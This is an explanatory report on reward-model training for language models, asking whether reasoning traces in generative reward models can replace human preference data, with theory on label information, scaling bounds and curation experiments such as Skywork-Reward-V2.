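# Data efficiency in reward-model training: can better reasoning replace more preference data?

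## How reward models are trained, and what substitution would mean

A reward model estimates how good a language model's answer to a prompt is. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. So developers collect many of these comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions where asking a person every time would be too slow.

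Reward models are most commonly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model scores a language model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model can also pick the best of several candidate answers when a language model is in use (best-of-N selection), or filter machine-written training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of the field organized around these uses.

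Preference comparisons are expensive and noisy. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with language models and choose between two replies at each turn. Their main dataset holds about 140,000 comparisons. When the researchers judged some of the same pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Some recent reward models, which write out an analysis before they judge, seem to get more out of each comparison. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,000 samples brought its model close to the performance of a rival trained on 2.5 million. Whether better reasoning can replace preference data depends on what the training consists of and what "replace"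 means.

### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label that usually records only which answer is better. Bai and colleagues also asked their crowdworkers how strong each preference was, but they used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and gave the remaining pairs equal weight.

The older kind of reward model, the scalar reward model, gives each answer a single number. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model (the backbone), remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. The labels never specify what that number should be. What connects the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

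P(y1 is preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the larger the gap, the closer the probability comes to 1. Training then minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs. The loss is small when the model gives the observed label a high probability.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, one answer says Canberra, the other says Sydney, and Canberra is labelled the better answer. An early version of the model scores Canberra 0.4 and Sydney 1.4. The gap is −1, the model's probability for the correct label is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises Canberra's score and lowers Sydney's, with a strength equal to one minus that probability, here 0.73. When the gap reaches +1, the probability is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 and the strength is 0.27. At a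 gap of +3, the strength is below 0.05. A pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore changes the model very little, which is one reason raw counts of pairs can mislead.

Only the difference between the scores for responses to the same prompt matters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a score of 1.9 has no meaning by itself. In Zhao's example of what a label leaves open, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records the choice but not how much the rater cared about caution relative to brevity, so the model has to infer this from many other pairs. Written reasoning could plausibly save data here, because a sentence that names the missing caveat directly identifies a feature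 that can only be inferred from labels alone.

### Models that write before they judge

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts words. It takes in the prompt and both answers, writes an evaluation (the reasoning trace) and ends with a verdict, typically the letter of the answer it judges better. Some versions grade one answer at a time, and Liu and colleagues describe one that gets its score from the probability the model assigns to words such as "Yes" and "No". *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the training goal as the expected share of verdicts that match the label. The content of the trace affects that goal only through the verdict it leads to.

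Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the trace changes the verdict. The prompt asks which of several chemical reactions is most likely, judging by oxidation-reduction potential. One answer correctly picks zinc displacing silver. The other discusses more of the options but wrongly picks magnesium displacing potassium. An ordinary trace led to a verdict for the second answer because of its thoroughness, while a trace that began by solving the problem led to a verdict for the first. The authors chose this case to illustrate their method, so it is little evidence of how often a better trace corrects the verdict.

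A prompted backbone can do this kind of judging without any reward-model training. Its accuracy is the untrained baseline, and a generative reward model starts from there. A scalar model with a newly initialised output layer starts close to chance, however capable its backbone. Some of its early preference pairs presumably go into training the new layer to express what the backbone already represents, so comparing the two kinds of model at small data sizes partly measures this difference in starting points.

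Training usually has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce sample evaluations written by a stronger "teacher" model. Chen and colleagues gave teachers such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a preference pair with its label and asked for a reasoning trace that justified the label. They then trained their own model on about 8,700 of these examples to predict every token (word or word fragment) of the trace and the verdict.

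Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, left the label out of the prompt they used to generate first drafts of the traces from their teacher, DeepSeek-V3. They also kept traces whose verdict contradicted the human label, because discarding them gave worse results. A "training example" in this stage can therefore be a preference label with an explanation attached, or the teacher's own judgment, which sometimes contradicts the label. In both cases, the teacher writes most of the training text.

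The second stage is reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues add it because models that only imitate traces tend to overfit to the patterns in them. The model now writes its own traces, so this stage needs only preference pairs and no teacher text. In *RM-R1*, the reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. Both groups use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the model judge the same pair several times (eight, for Zhang and colleagues), compares each attempt's reward with the group average, and makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. If all the verdicts on a pair agree, every attempt earns the same reward, and the pair contributes nothing to the reward signal in that round.

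The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper about language models in general, notes that this kind of training therefore reinforces any trace that ends in a correct answer. The problem looks worse for judging than for mathematics, because a muddled comparison of two answers still picks the right one half the time, while a muddled derivation rarely produces the right number.

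### Pairwise accuracy and the benchmarks

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs held back from training that it ranks as the label does. For a scalar model this means giving the preferred answer the higher number, and for a generative model it means naming that answer in the verdict. Guessing scores 50%. Six public benchmarks supply most of the test pairs in this literature:

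- *RewardBench* (2024), the first comprehensive benchmark of the kind, covers chat, reasoning and safety with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, uses mostly unseen human prompts and, in most of its sections, asks the model to find the one good answer among four.
- *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a model notices small errors and resists being swayed by style.
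- RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness across many fine-grained everyday scenarios, and includes best-of-N tests.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines human preferences with tasks that have checkable answers, as a cheap proxy for how RLHF would turn out.
- JudgeBench collects difficult pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Accuracy scores from different benchmarks are not always on the same scale. Malik and colleagues point out that guessing among four answers gives 25%, so a score of 75% with four answers is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, while the same score on ordinary pairs is half of the way. An average over several benchmarks mixes the two scales. Scores on smaller benchmarks are also less precise. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, which at 75% accuracy implies a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of prompts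 alone. For the 22,991 pairs that Zhang and colleagues take from PPE, it is about 0.3 points. If two models score within a point of each other on RewardBench 2, the true difference could easily be a point or two in either direction.

### What it would mean to replace data

Estimating how much data a method saves requires a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples with everything else held fixed. Bai and colleagues drew such curves for scalar models. They went through their data only once, so the accuracy at each point in the run also indicates what a dataset of that size would have achieved. Accuracy rose roughly log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the data added about the same number of points, though they found less regular patterns on some other data.

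The question can now be put exactly. Fix the backbone, the source of the preference pairs, the benchmark and the scoring setup (the prompts, metrics and data versions used to run it). Let A(n) be the accuracy of a plain method after n preference pairs, and B(m) the accuracy after m pairs of a method that differs only in its reasoning. Then look for the multiple k at which

A(k × m) = B(m).

This report calls k the data-equivalence ratio, which is not a standard term. It is how many times as many plain preference pairs would be needed to get the same improvement without the new method. If k is about 1, the reasoning has replaced no data. If k is 10, 5,000 pairs with the new method give the same improvement as 50,000 without it. k may vary with m, so a ratio measured at 5,000 pairs may not hold at 500,000.

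This ratio is very sensitive to the slope of the plain curve. In a hypothetical case, better reasoning adds 1.5 points at equal data. If ten times more plain data adds 3 points, the ratio is 10^(1.5/3), or about 3. If ten times more plain data adds only 1 point, the ratio is 10^1.5, or about 32. If the plain curve has gone flat below the new method's score, no amount of plain data will match it and the ratio does not exist. A large ratio can therefore come from a modest improvement when more plain data adds little. A flatter curve also magnifies errors. With a slope of 1 point, misjudging the improvement by a single point changes the ratio tenfold.

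People who say that reasoning makes reward models "data-efficient" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Substitution could mean that a method needs fewer labels to reach the same score, which the data-equivalence ratio measures. Chen and colleagues call some of their models remarkably data-efficient because these needed 8,700 examples for the first training stage, against the 800,000 behind the DeepSeek-distilled models that they also tried as a starting point. But both figures count examples for imitation, and the 800,000 were used to make general reasoning models, not judges. Both sorts of model then went through reinforcement learning on preference pairs. The comparison may well show a way to prepare a backbone with fewer examples, but it does not measure how many preference labels were saved.

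A different claim is that the method reaches a higher ceiling, a score that the plain method would not reach with any amount of data. Zhang and colleagues argue along these lines. After both training stages, their model with mixed reasoning styles scored 78.7 on questions with objectively correct answers, while a version that only listed many criteria scored 71.5 and, they say, had hit a ceiling. They may be right, but both versions had the same amount of training data, and results at one data size cannot show whether a model has stopped improving or would still improve slowly with more data. Showing a ceiling requires results at several sizes, with no gain over the last few. A method may also improve faster without reaching a higher ceiling, in which case it saves labels for a small project but not for a large one.

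Total effort includes more than labels, and Zhang and colleagues give unusually clear figures for the rest. Each of their first-stage examples took about two reasoning passes by the teacher and averaged 648 tokens. In the second stage a trace averaged 725 tokens, so eight attempts at one pair use about 5,800 tokens each time the pair comes up. Once in use, the finished model generates about 731 tokens for every judgement, while a scalar model generates none. Liu and colleagues cite work by Singhi and colleagues suggesting that, on a given computing budget, generating more candidate answers can be more effective than running a generative reward model to check them. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. If a preference label takes an hour of a specialist doctor's time, several thousand extra tokens cost little by comparison, but a team that already owns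 a million usable pairs may find that the scalar model costs less.

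## What theory says about how much a preference label can teach

Reasoning can replace preference labels only if it supplies information that would otherwise have to come from the labels, so it helps to know how much information a label contains. Simple information theory gives a rough answer. Proofs about idealised reward models give more detailed answers, but each depends on assumptions that real reward models break.

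### Bits in a label and bits in an explanation

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary regression, where every example comes with a measured quantity. A label carries less than one bit if the model can already predict it better than chance. For example, if the model correctly gives one response a 90% chance of being preferred, the label adds 0.47 bits on average.

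Noise reduces the figure further. If raters pick the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time, a label carries at most 1 − H(0.25) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the uncertainty that the errors add. This comes to about 0.19 bits, so it takes more than five such labels to match one clean label. That error rate is plausible, since two raters who each made independent errors at that rate would agree on 62.5% of pairs, and Bai and colleagues' researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63%. Real errors are probably more common on close calls, so labels on clear-cut pairs would carry more than 0.19 bits and labels on near-ties less.

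An explanation by a teacher model seems to supply the reasons for a preference. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists these reasons among the things that pairwise comparisons leave out. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training text contains very roughly 3 bits of information per token. At that rate, each of Zhang and colleagues' 648-token examples would contain about 1,900 bits, the same amount of information as ten thousand noisy labels.

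That comparison is misleading because most of those bits concern the teacher's wording and judgment. If the teacher was given the label, its explanation can contain that one bit about the rater's choice, plus the teacher's prior knowledge of what people like. Without the label, the explanation can contain only that prior knowledge, which may still help a smaller model. Some of this knowledge may come from human preference labels used to train the teacher, which the student's sample count doesn't include.

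A teacher's judgment can also conflict with what users want. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that models revised with and without a user's feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed the user's problem less often, yet a language model judge preferred them in most settings. A student that learned from this judge's explanations could learn its preferences very precisely and still be wrong about what the user wants.

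The reinforcement learning stage has a different limit. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, however many tokens the attempt takes. For a generative reward model, the eight attempts at a pair are all rewarded using the same label, so together they provide at most one bit about the rater. They may still teach the model a lot about which of its own tendencies lead to correct verdicts.

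### When a trace teaches more than a label

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) gives a precise theory of how many examples a trace, or chain of thought (CoT), can save. A trace is the intermediate steps of a computation. The learner has to find the true rule in a finite list of candidates. If it sees only inputs and outputs, a wrong rule that errs on a share ε of inputs is ruled out by about one in every 1/ε examples. If it also sees the steps, an example rules out a wrong rule whenever the rule's steps or output differ from the true ones.

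The number of examples that suffices is

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε),

where |H| is the number of candidate rules and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The quantity I(ε) is −log of the probability that a wrong rule matches the true one in both steps and output, taken for the hardest wrong rule to detect among those with an error above ε. With outputs alone, ε takes the place of I(ε). Suppose the hardest wrong rule gives a wrong output for 1% of inputs but takes different steps for half of them. Then I is 0.69 instead of 0.01, and the learner needs about 70 times fewer examples.

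The saving varies widely with the task. In a simulation with small finite automata (simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and accept or reject it), the theory predicted a saving of about 600-fold for strings of ten symbols, and the measured saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. In another simulation, with a simple rule that generates a sequence one symbol at a time, the predicted saving was 6-fold and the measured saving about 5-fold. When the steps have no connection to the output, the saving disappears. Traces can do harm if none of the learner's candidate rules can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues give an example in which one rule predicts every output correctly but every rule gets every trace wrong, so a learner that tries to match both output and trace has no basis for choosing among the rules.

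*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives a related condition for feedback in ordinary language. Such feedback is better than a reward alone when any two reward functions that fit the feedback also make similar predictions about new actions.

These results make the reductions in data claimed for reasoning reward models plausible in principle, but they do not apply directly to reward-model training. The large reductions occur when the same rule produces both the steps and the output, whereas in reward-model training a language model usually writes the steps and a person supplies the label. The steps are likely to fit the label better for a mathematics problem, where sound steps lead to the answer that a rater should prefer, than for a choice between two poems.

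### How many pairs a reward model needs

The number of pairs needed depends on how much the model has to learn as well as on the bits in each label. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a scalar reward model in which training changes only the last layer. The frozen backbone turns each prompt and answer into d numbers, the features φ(x, y). The true reward is a weighted sum of them, ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Training has to estimate the d weights in θ* from n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

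‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ).

The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two answers, measured over the training pairs, and C is a constant. The full version adds a term, λB², for cases where the training pairs leave some combination of features untested. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and keeping the same error with twice as many features takes about twice as many.

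The quantity γ is 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), where LB is the largest reward that the model allows. It is small when rewards can be far apart, because when one answer is much better than the other, the label shows which one won but almost nothing about the margin. Under the formula, raising LB from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 19.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Zhu and colleagues describe how labellers on OpenAI's InstructGPT project ranked several answers, and how each ranking was then split into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, but it has only 24 possible outcomes, so the six pairs together hold at most 4.6 bits.

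No other way of using the same labels does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. A method that needs far fewer pairs must therefore use knowledge from elsewhere, and pretraining is an obvious source. If a rater follows one of 1,024 equally plausible rules, finding the right one takes at least ten noiseless labels, since each label can at best halve the list. It takes at least about 53 if the rater errs a quarter of the time. If pretraining has already narrowed the list to 32 rules, and the true rule is still among them, these minimums fall to five and about 27.

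Knowing that few criteria matter saves pairs in a similar way. Yao and colleagues keep the linear model but assume that only k of the d weights differ from zero. The best achievable squared error then falls from the order of d/n to the order of (k/n) log(d/k). Llama-3.2-1B, a backbone they use in their tests, has 2,048 features in its last layer. If only ten of these mattered, the numerator would drop from 2,048 to about 53, which cuts the pairs needed by a factor of nearly 40 (ignoring constants). Knowing which ten matter would lower the numerator further, to 10.

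This last step is perhaps the clearest theoretical case for rubrics and traces that name criteria. But if the list omits a criterion that raters care about, more labels won't remove the resulting error.

Yao and colleagues' experiments show a much smaller benefit. Adding a penalty that pushes weights towards zero raised accuracy on human preference data by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. The share of weights in use also rose with more data, on one dataset from about 4.5% with 800 pairs to 7.5% with 3,200. This may be partly because they weakened the penalty for larger datasets, but it would also be expected if human preferences depend on many small considerations.

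Estimating rewards accurately on the training pairs does not guarantee good answers later. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers where always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many training pairs there are. They trace such failures to answers that rarely appear in the data, whose estimated rewards can be far too high. Lowering the estimates for rarely seen answers avoids the problem, and the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training pairs.

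### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much M comparisons can improve a language model's answers. Their mathematical model has a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (unrelated to the function σ in the Bradley–Terry formula). Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p.

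Someone chooses M pairs of responses without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up, and raters label the pairs. Then a prompt arrives and a policy, representing the language model, picks a relevant response. A base policy that has no information about rewards gets an average reward of μ. The gain is how far an informed policy's reward exceeds μ.

The informed policy may not stray too far from the base policy. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, must average no more than K. Developers impose limits like this because pushing hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes the true quality of the answers worse. For best-of-N selection, K is log N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a K of about 1.8. Every policy within the limit satisfies

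gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where the logarithms are natural.

The proof treats the two terms separately. For K, it compares the informed policy with the base policy, whose choices are independent of the rewards. High rewards are rare under a normal distribution, so a policy that picks them often must differ greatly from the base policy. A divergence of K allows a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

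The proof derives the dependence on M by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and given the data, the expected reward of any other response is no higher than average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the new prompt. At best, the policy picks the one with the highest reward, and the expected maximum of N independent normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N).

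This second step allows the policy to know the exact reward of every response in the dataset, so within this model, adding strengths, reasons or critiques to the same comparisons cannot raise the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. As K and p√(2M) grow, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The same ceiling applies when the labels are noisy, and the achievable gain grows in the same way, with a constant that depends on the noise.

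A factor of √2 in the gain is small, but it corresponds to a very large factor in the amount of data. With p = 1, the ceiling would allow about 700 comparisons to produce the gain that this construction approaches with a million. The theory therefore describes the shape of diminishing returns well but barely constrains the data-equivalence ratio.

The ceiling rises slowly between the two dataset sizes in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, 9,000 and 2.5 million, if K is large enough not to matter.

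| | Ceiling at M = 9,000 | Ceiling at M = 2.5 million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 4.43σ | 5.55σ | 25% |
| p = 0.01 | 3.22σ | 4.65σ | 44% |

A dataset 278 times as large raises the ceiling by a quarter to a half. In practice, K will often matter, because best-of-N selection would need an N of about 14 million to reach the ceiling for the larger dataset with p = 1. With the best of 16 answers, K sets the ceiling at about 1.9σ in all four cases. These figures describe the reward of the chosen answers, not pairwise accuracy. The gain in pairwise accuracy per doubling of data has to be measured.

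### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, had a smaller model write 600 answers to each, and grouped these into 300 pairs. The 70B model's scores determined the labels. They then trained scalar reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, each reward model chose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the researchers recorded the highest average score the 70B model gave its choices.

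A curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peak scores (the R² of the fit) when the labels were noiseless, and about 95 to 96% when Bradley–Terry noise changed about a third of them. Curves that grow in proportion to √M and M fitted much worse, accounting for 80% and 57% of the variation, respectively, for the smallest model.

There is strong evidence for diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape over this range. For the 0.6B model, their R² values were 0.992 and 0.990 without noise, and the plain logarithm fit slightly better with noise. The square root fit the larger models better. Because the researchers fitted a and b to the data, the test can't show whether the height of the ceiling is right.

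The good fit is interesting, but it does not confirm the formula's assumptions, for two further reasons. First, the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore combines the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied prompts. Second, the reward models were choosing among new answers to new prompts, none of which anyone had compared. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain for such answers, because it assumes that every answer's reward is independent of the others. The reward models must have learned features that carry over from one answer to another.

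### Whether reasoning could stand in for data

The ceiling depends on M only through the product pM, so multiplying p by ten changes it exactly as much as collecting ten times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts, and add that p is not central to their analysis.

In the formal model, p describes which responses suit which prompts, so nothing that a reward model writes can change it. Reasoning could raise p only in a looser sense, as the share of past comparisons that a model can use on a new prompt. A trace that names the missing caveat in Zhao's medical example, for instance, points to a fault that also occurs in legal and financial advice. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not vary p in either sense.

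If this interpretation is right, it limits how much data reasoning can replace. Since p cannot exceed 1, reasoning that starts from p = 0.01 can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a factor of 100. For 9,000 samples to match 2.5 million in this way, plain training would have to start with p below 0.4%. Reasoning would save the least data on narrow tasks, where prompts are similar and p is already high.

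### Pretraining, related answers and shared errors

This theory leaves out most of the information about good answers in a pretrained backbone. With M = 0, Aouad and colleagues' formula allows no gain, yet the untrained baseline often scores above chance. Zhu and colleagues include pretraining only as fixed features, and their estimate uses no prior information about which features are good. So neither formula can separate the effect of better reasoning from the advantage that pretraining gives a generative reward model.

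Zhu and colleagues assume that answers with similar features have similar rewards, so one comparison provides information about many others, while Aouad and colleagues assume that it provides none. Real answers are somewhere in between, and a reasoning trace presumably adds less when one comparison already provides more information about others. For example, if the features already link all the answers that lack a caveat, a trace that names the caveat adds little.

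Systematic errors are a more serious omission, because errors that raters share do not average out over many labels as Bradley–Terry noise does. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' ratings of two answers side by side with their ratings of answers one at a time. The two methods produced inconsistent preferences for 58% of 500 comparisons, which the researchers attribute to annotators paying attention to different qualities in each setting. If raters consistently favour longer answers, more labels will teach a scalar model to favour length with greater confidence. A teacher asked to justify those labels may well cite a plausible reason, such as thoroughness, and a student could then learn the bias from fewer examples.

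## Experiments that change the amount of preference data

The number of preference pairs a better method saves depends on how much accuracy each doubling of ordinary data adds. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate from a 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts that each doubling, up to 65,000 pairs, raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a language model to answer questions by browsing the web, reported a gain of about 1.8 points per doubling.

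Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their own results:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of preference pairs. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 pairs would reach 72%. The slope depends on the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual convention in this literature, each doubling of the data adds about 1.0 point, close to the summarization estimate. In base 10 it would add only 0.45. A method that improves accuracy by 1.5 points would then be worth 2.7 times as many pairs on the first reading and ten times as many on the second. The trade between data and model size is the same in either base: matching one doubling of the data takes about 4.4 times as many parameters.

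The formula also undercounts the data, because D leaves out the large stock of comparisons, cheap to collect, that Bai and colleagues used for "preference model pretraining" before training on their own comparisons. They found less regular patterns on other data, including the 2020 summarization comparisons. The slope seems to depend on the dataset and backbone, so a slope from one project is a poor guide to the slope in another.

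### More pairs, or more relevant ones

Shen and colleagues tested this on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs: Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, UltraFeedback (whose answers and labels both come from language models), votes by users of the chatbot comparison site LMSYS Arena, and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They trained scalar reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes.

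More data helped on held-out pairs from the same dataset. SafeRLHF had the largest average gains, 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less per doubling than the smaller ones, perhaps because a stronger backbone already represents more of the information in the labels.

For most datasets, more data did not improve the score on most sections of RewardBench, and it sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback did best on chat at every sample size, Bai and colleagues' data did best on reasoning, and SafeRLHF did best on safety. In one comparison, presumably on safety, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Bai and colleagues. The data-equivalence ratio requires a fixed source of pairs because this comparison would otherwise give a ratio of at least 14 without any change of method.

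The same researchers also flipped 30% of the labels at random. Their models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". That description is too generous, because random guessing already scores 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 65% accuracy keeps 93% of its peak but loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Even so, the loss is about what theory would predict for random errors. Flipping 30% of clean labels leaves about 0.12 bits of information in each, which is like shrinking the dataset eightfold, or halving it three times. At a loss of 1 to 2 points per halving, the total would be 3 to 6 points. More pairs can make up for random errors but not for systematic ones, which seem to cause most of the harm in the largest experiment on curation.

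### How Skywork curated 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 40 million preference pairs that a team at Skywork AI gathered from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pool. The team removed duplicates and any pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. The researchers kept 26 million pairs after curation and used them to train scalar reward models of at most 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

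The first of two curation stages covered fewer than a million pairs and began from a seed of 80,000 pairs that Skywork had released earlier. Language models described each pair's task type, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities the user wanted, and how to judge that particular case. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult the strongest available models but had to make the final decision themselves. The team calls the resulting labels "gold."

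Eight rounds followed, each with three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models (the silver set) and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, they looked up the probability p that the reward model gave to the correct label, and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. They took eight if the model was wrong (p at or below 0.5), and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair that the model got right with 60% confidence brought in four new pairs, and one that it got right with 90% confidence brought in one.
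3. A group of language models labelled the new pairs. Their prompt included similar gold pairs as worked examples, and the team combined repeated votes from each model and then across models.

The retrieval rule directs the labelling effort to the kinds of pairs that the current reward model gets wrong.

The second stage filtered the tens of millions of remaining pairs without human annotators. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair only if its original label matched the choice of this model and of either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. They later reversed the labels of the 14 million discarded pairs and added those too, which raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

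The number of human labels was small. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, these would cost between about $8,000 and $80,000. Liu and colleagues give a looser upper limit of 500,000 human-verified pairs, which would still be under 2% of the final training set.

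### What curation added

To separate quantity from quality, Liu and colleagues used an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs. They trained reward models on the data accumulated by each round of the first stage, with four kinds of curation. The average benchmark scores were:

| Data so far | No curation | Language models and reward model only | With human guidance | With human guidance, rejected labels reversed |
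|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| After round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

If this version of the first stage also ended near a million pairs, the data doubled about 3.6 times. That works out to a gain of about 0.6 points per doubling for uncurated data and more than 2 for human-guided data. Curated data helped most in the second stage, but another 12 million uncurated pairs did not lift the model above its seed.

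These curves show how unstable a data-equivalence ratio can be, even within one experiment. After round 8, human-guided curation was 6.8 points ahead of no curation. At 0.6 points per doubling, closing that gap would take more than 2,000 times as much uncurated data. If the second-stage trend continued, no amount would close it. Neither estimate involves a reward model that reasons.

Pooling datasets did not help either. The team trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data scored 68.9 on average, and the best model trained on a single dataset scored 69.4. The difference is small, but the model trained on the combined data should have scored higher if the number of pairs were what mattered.

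Another set of tests measured the effects of individual steps in the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, which the team says may be chance. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-verified pairs before they judged improved the reward model by 0.9 points compared with using their unaided labels. Machine filtering looks somewhat better over the full eight rounds, ending 2 points above no curation, but it stayed well below the human-guided versions.

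"Human curation" here includes a good deal of machine help, and a further test shows how much the help mattered. The same annotators curated three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the machine-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
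| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before curation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain is therefore too small to be evidence that unaided annotators improved the data, but the 3.2-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

Here, the extra information reached the reward model only through better labels. Annotators looked up the fact or ran the code before deciding which answer was better, and the model was trained only on their decisions. A generative reward model would do similar work each time it judges, so careful labelling may give a scalar model some of the same gains without generating a reasoning trace for every judgement.

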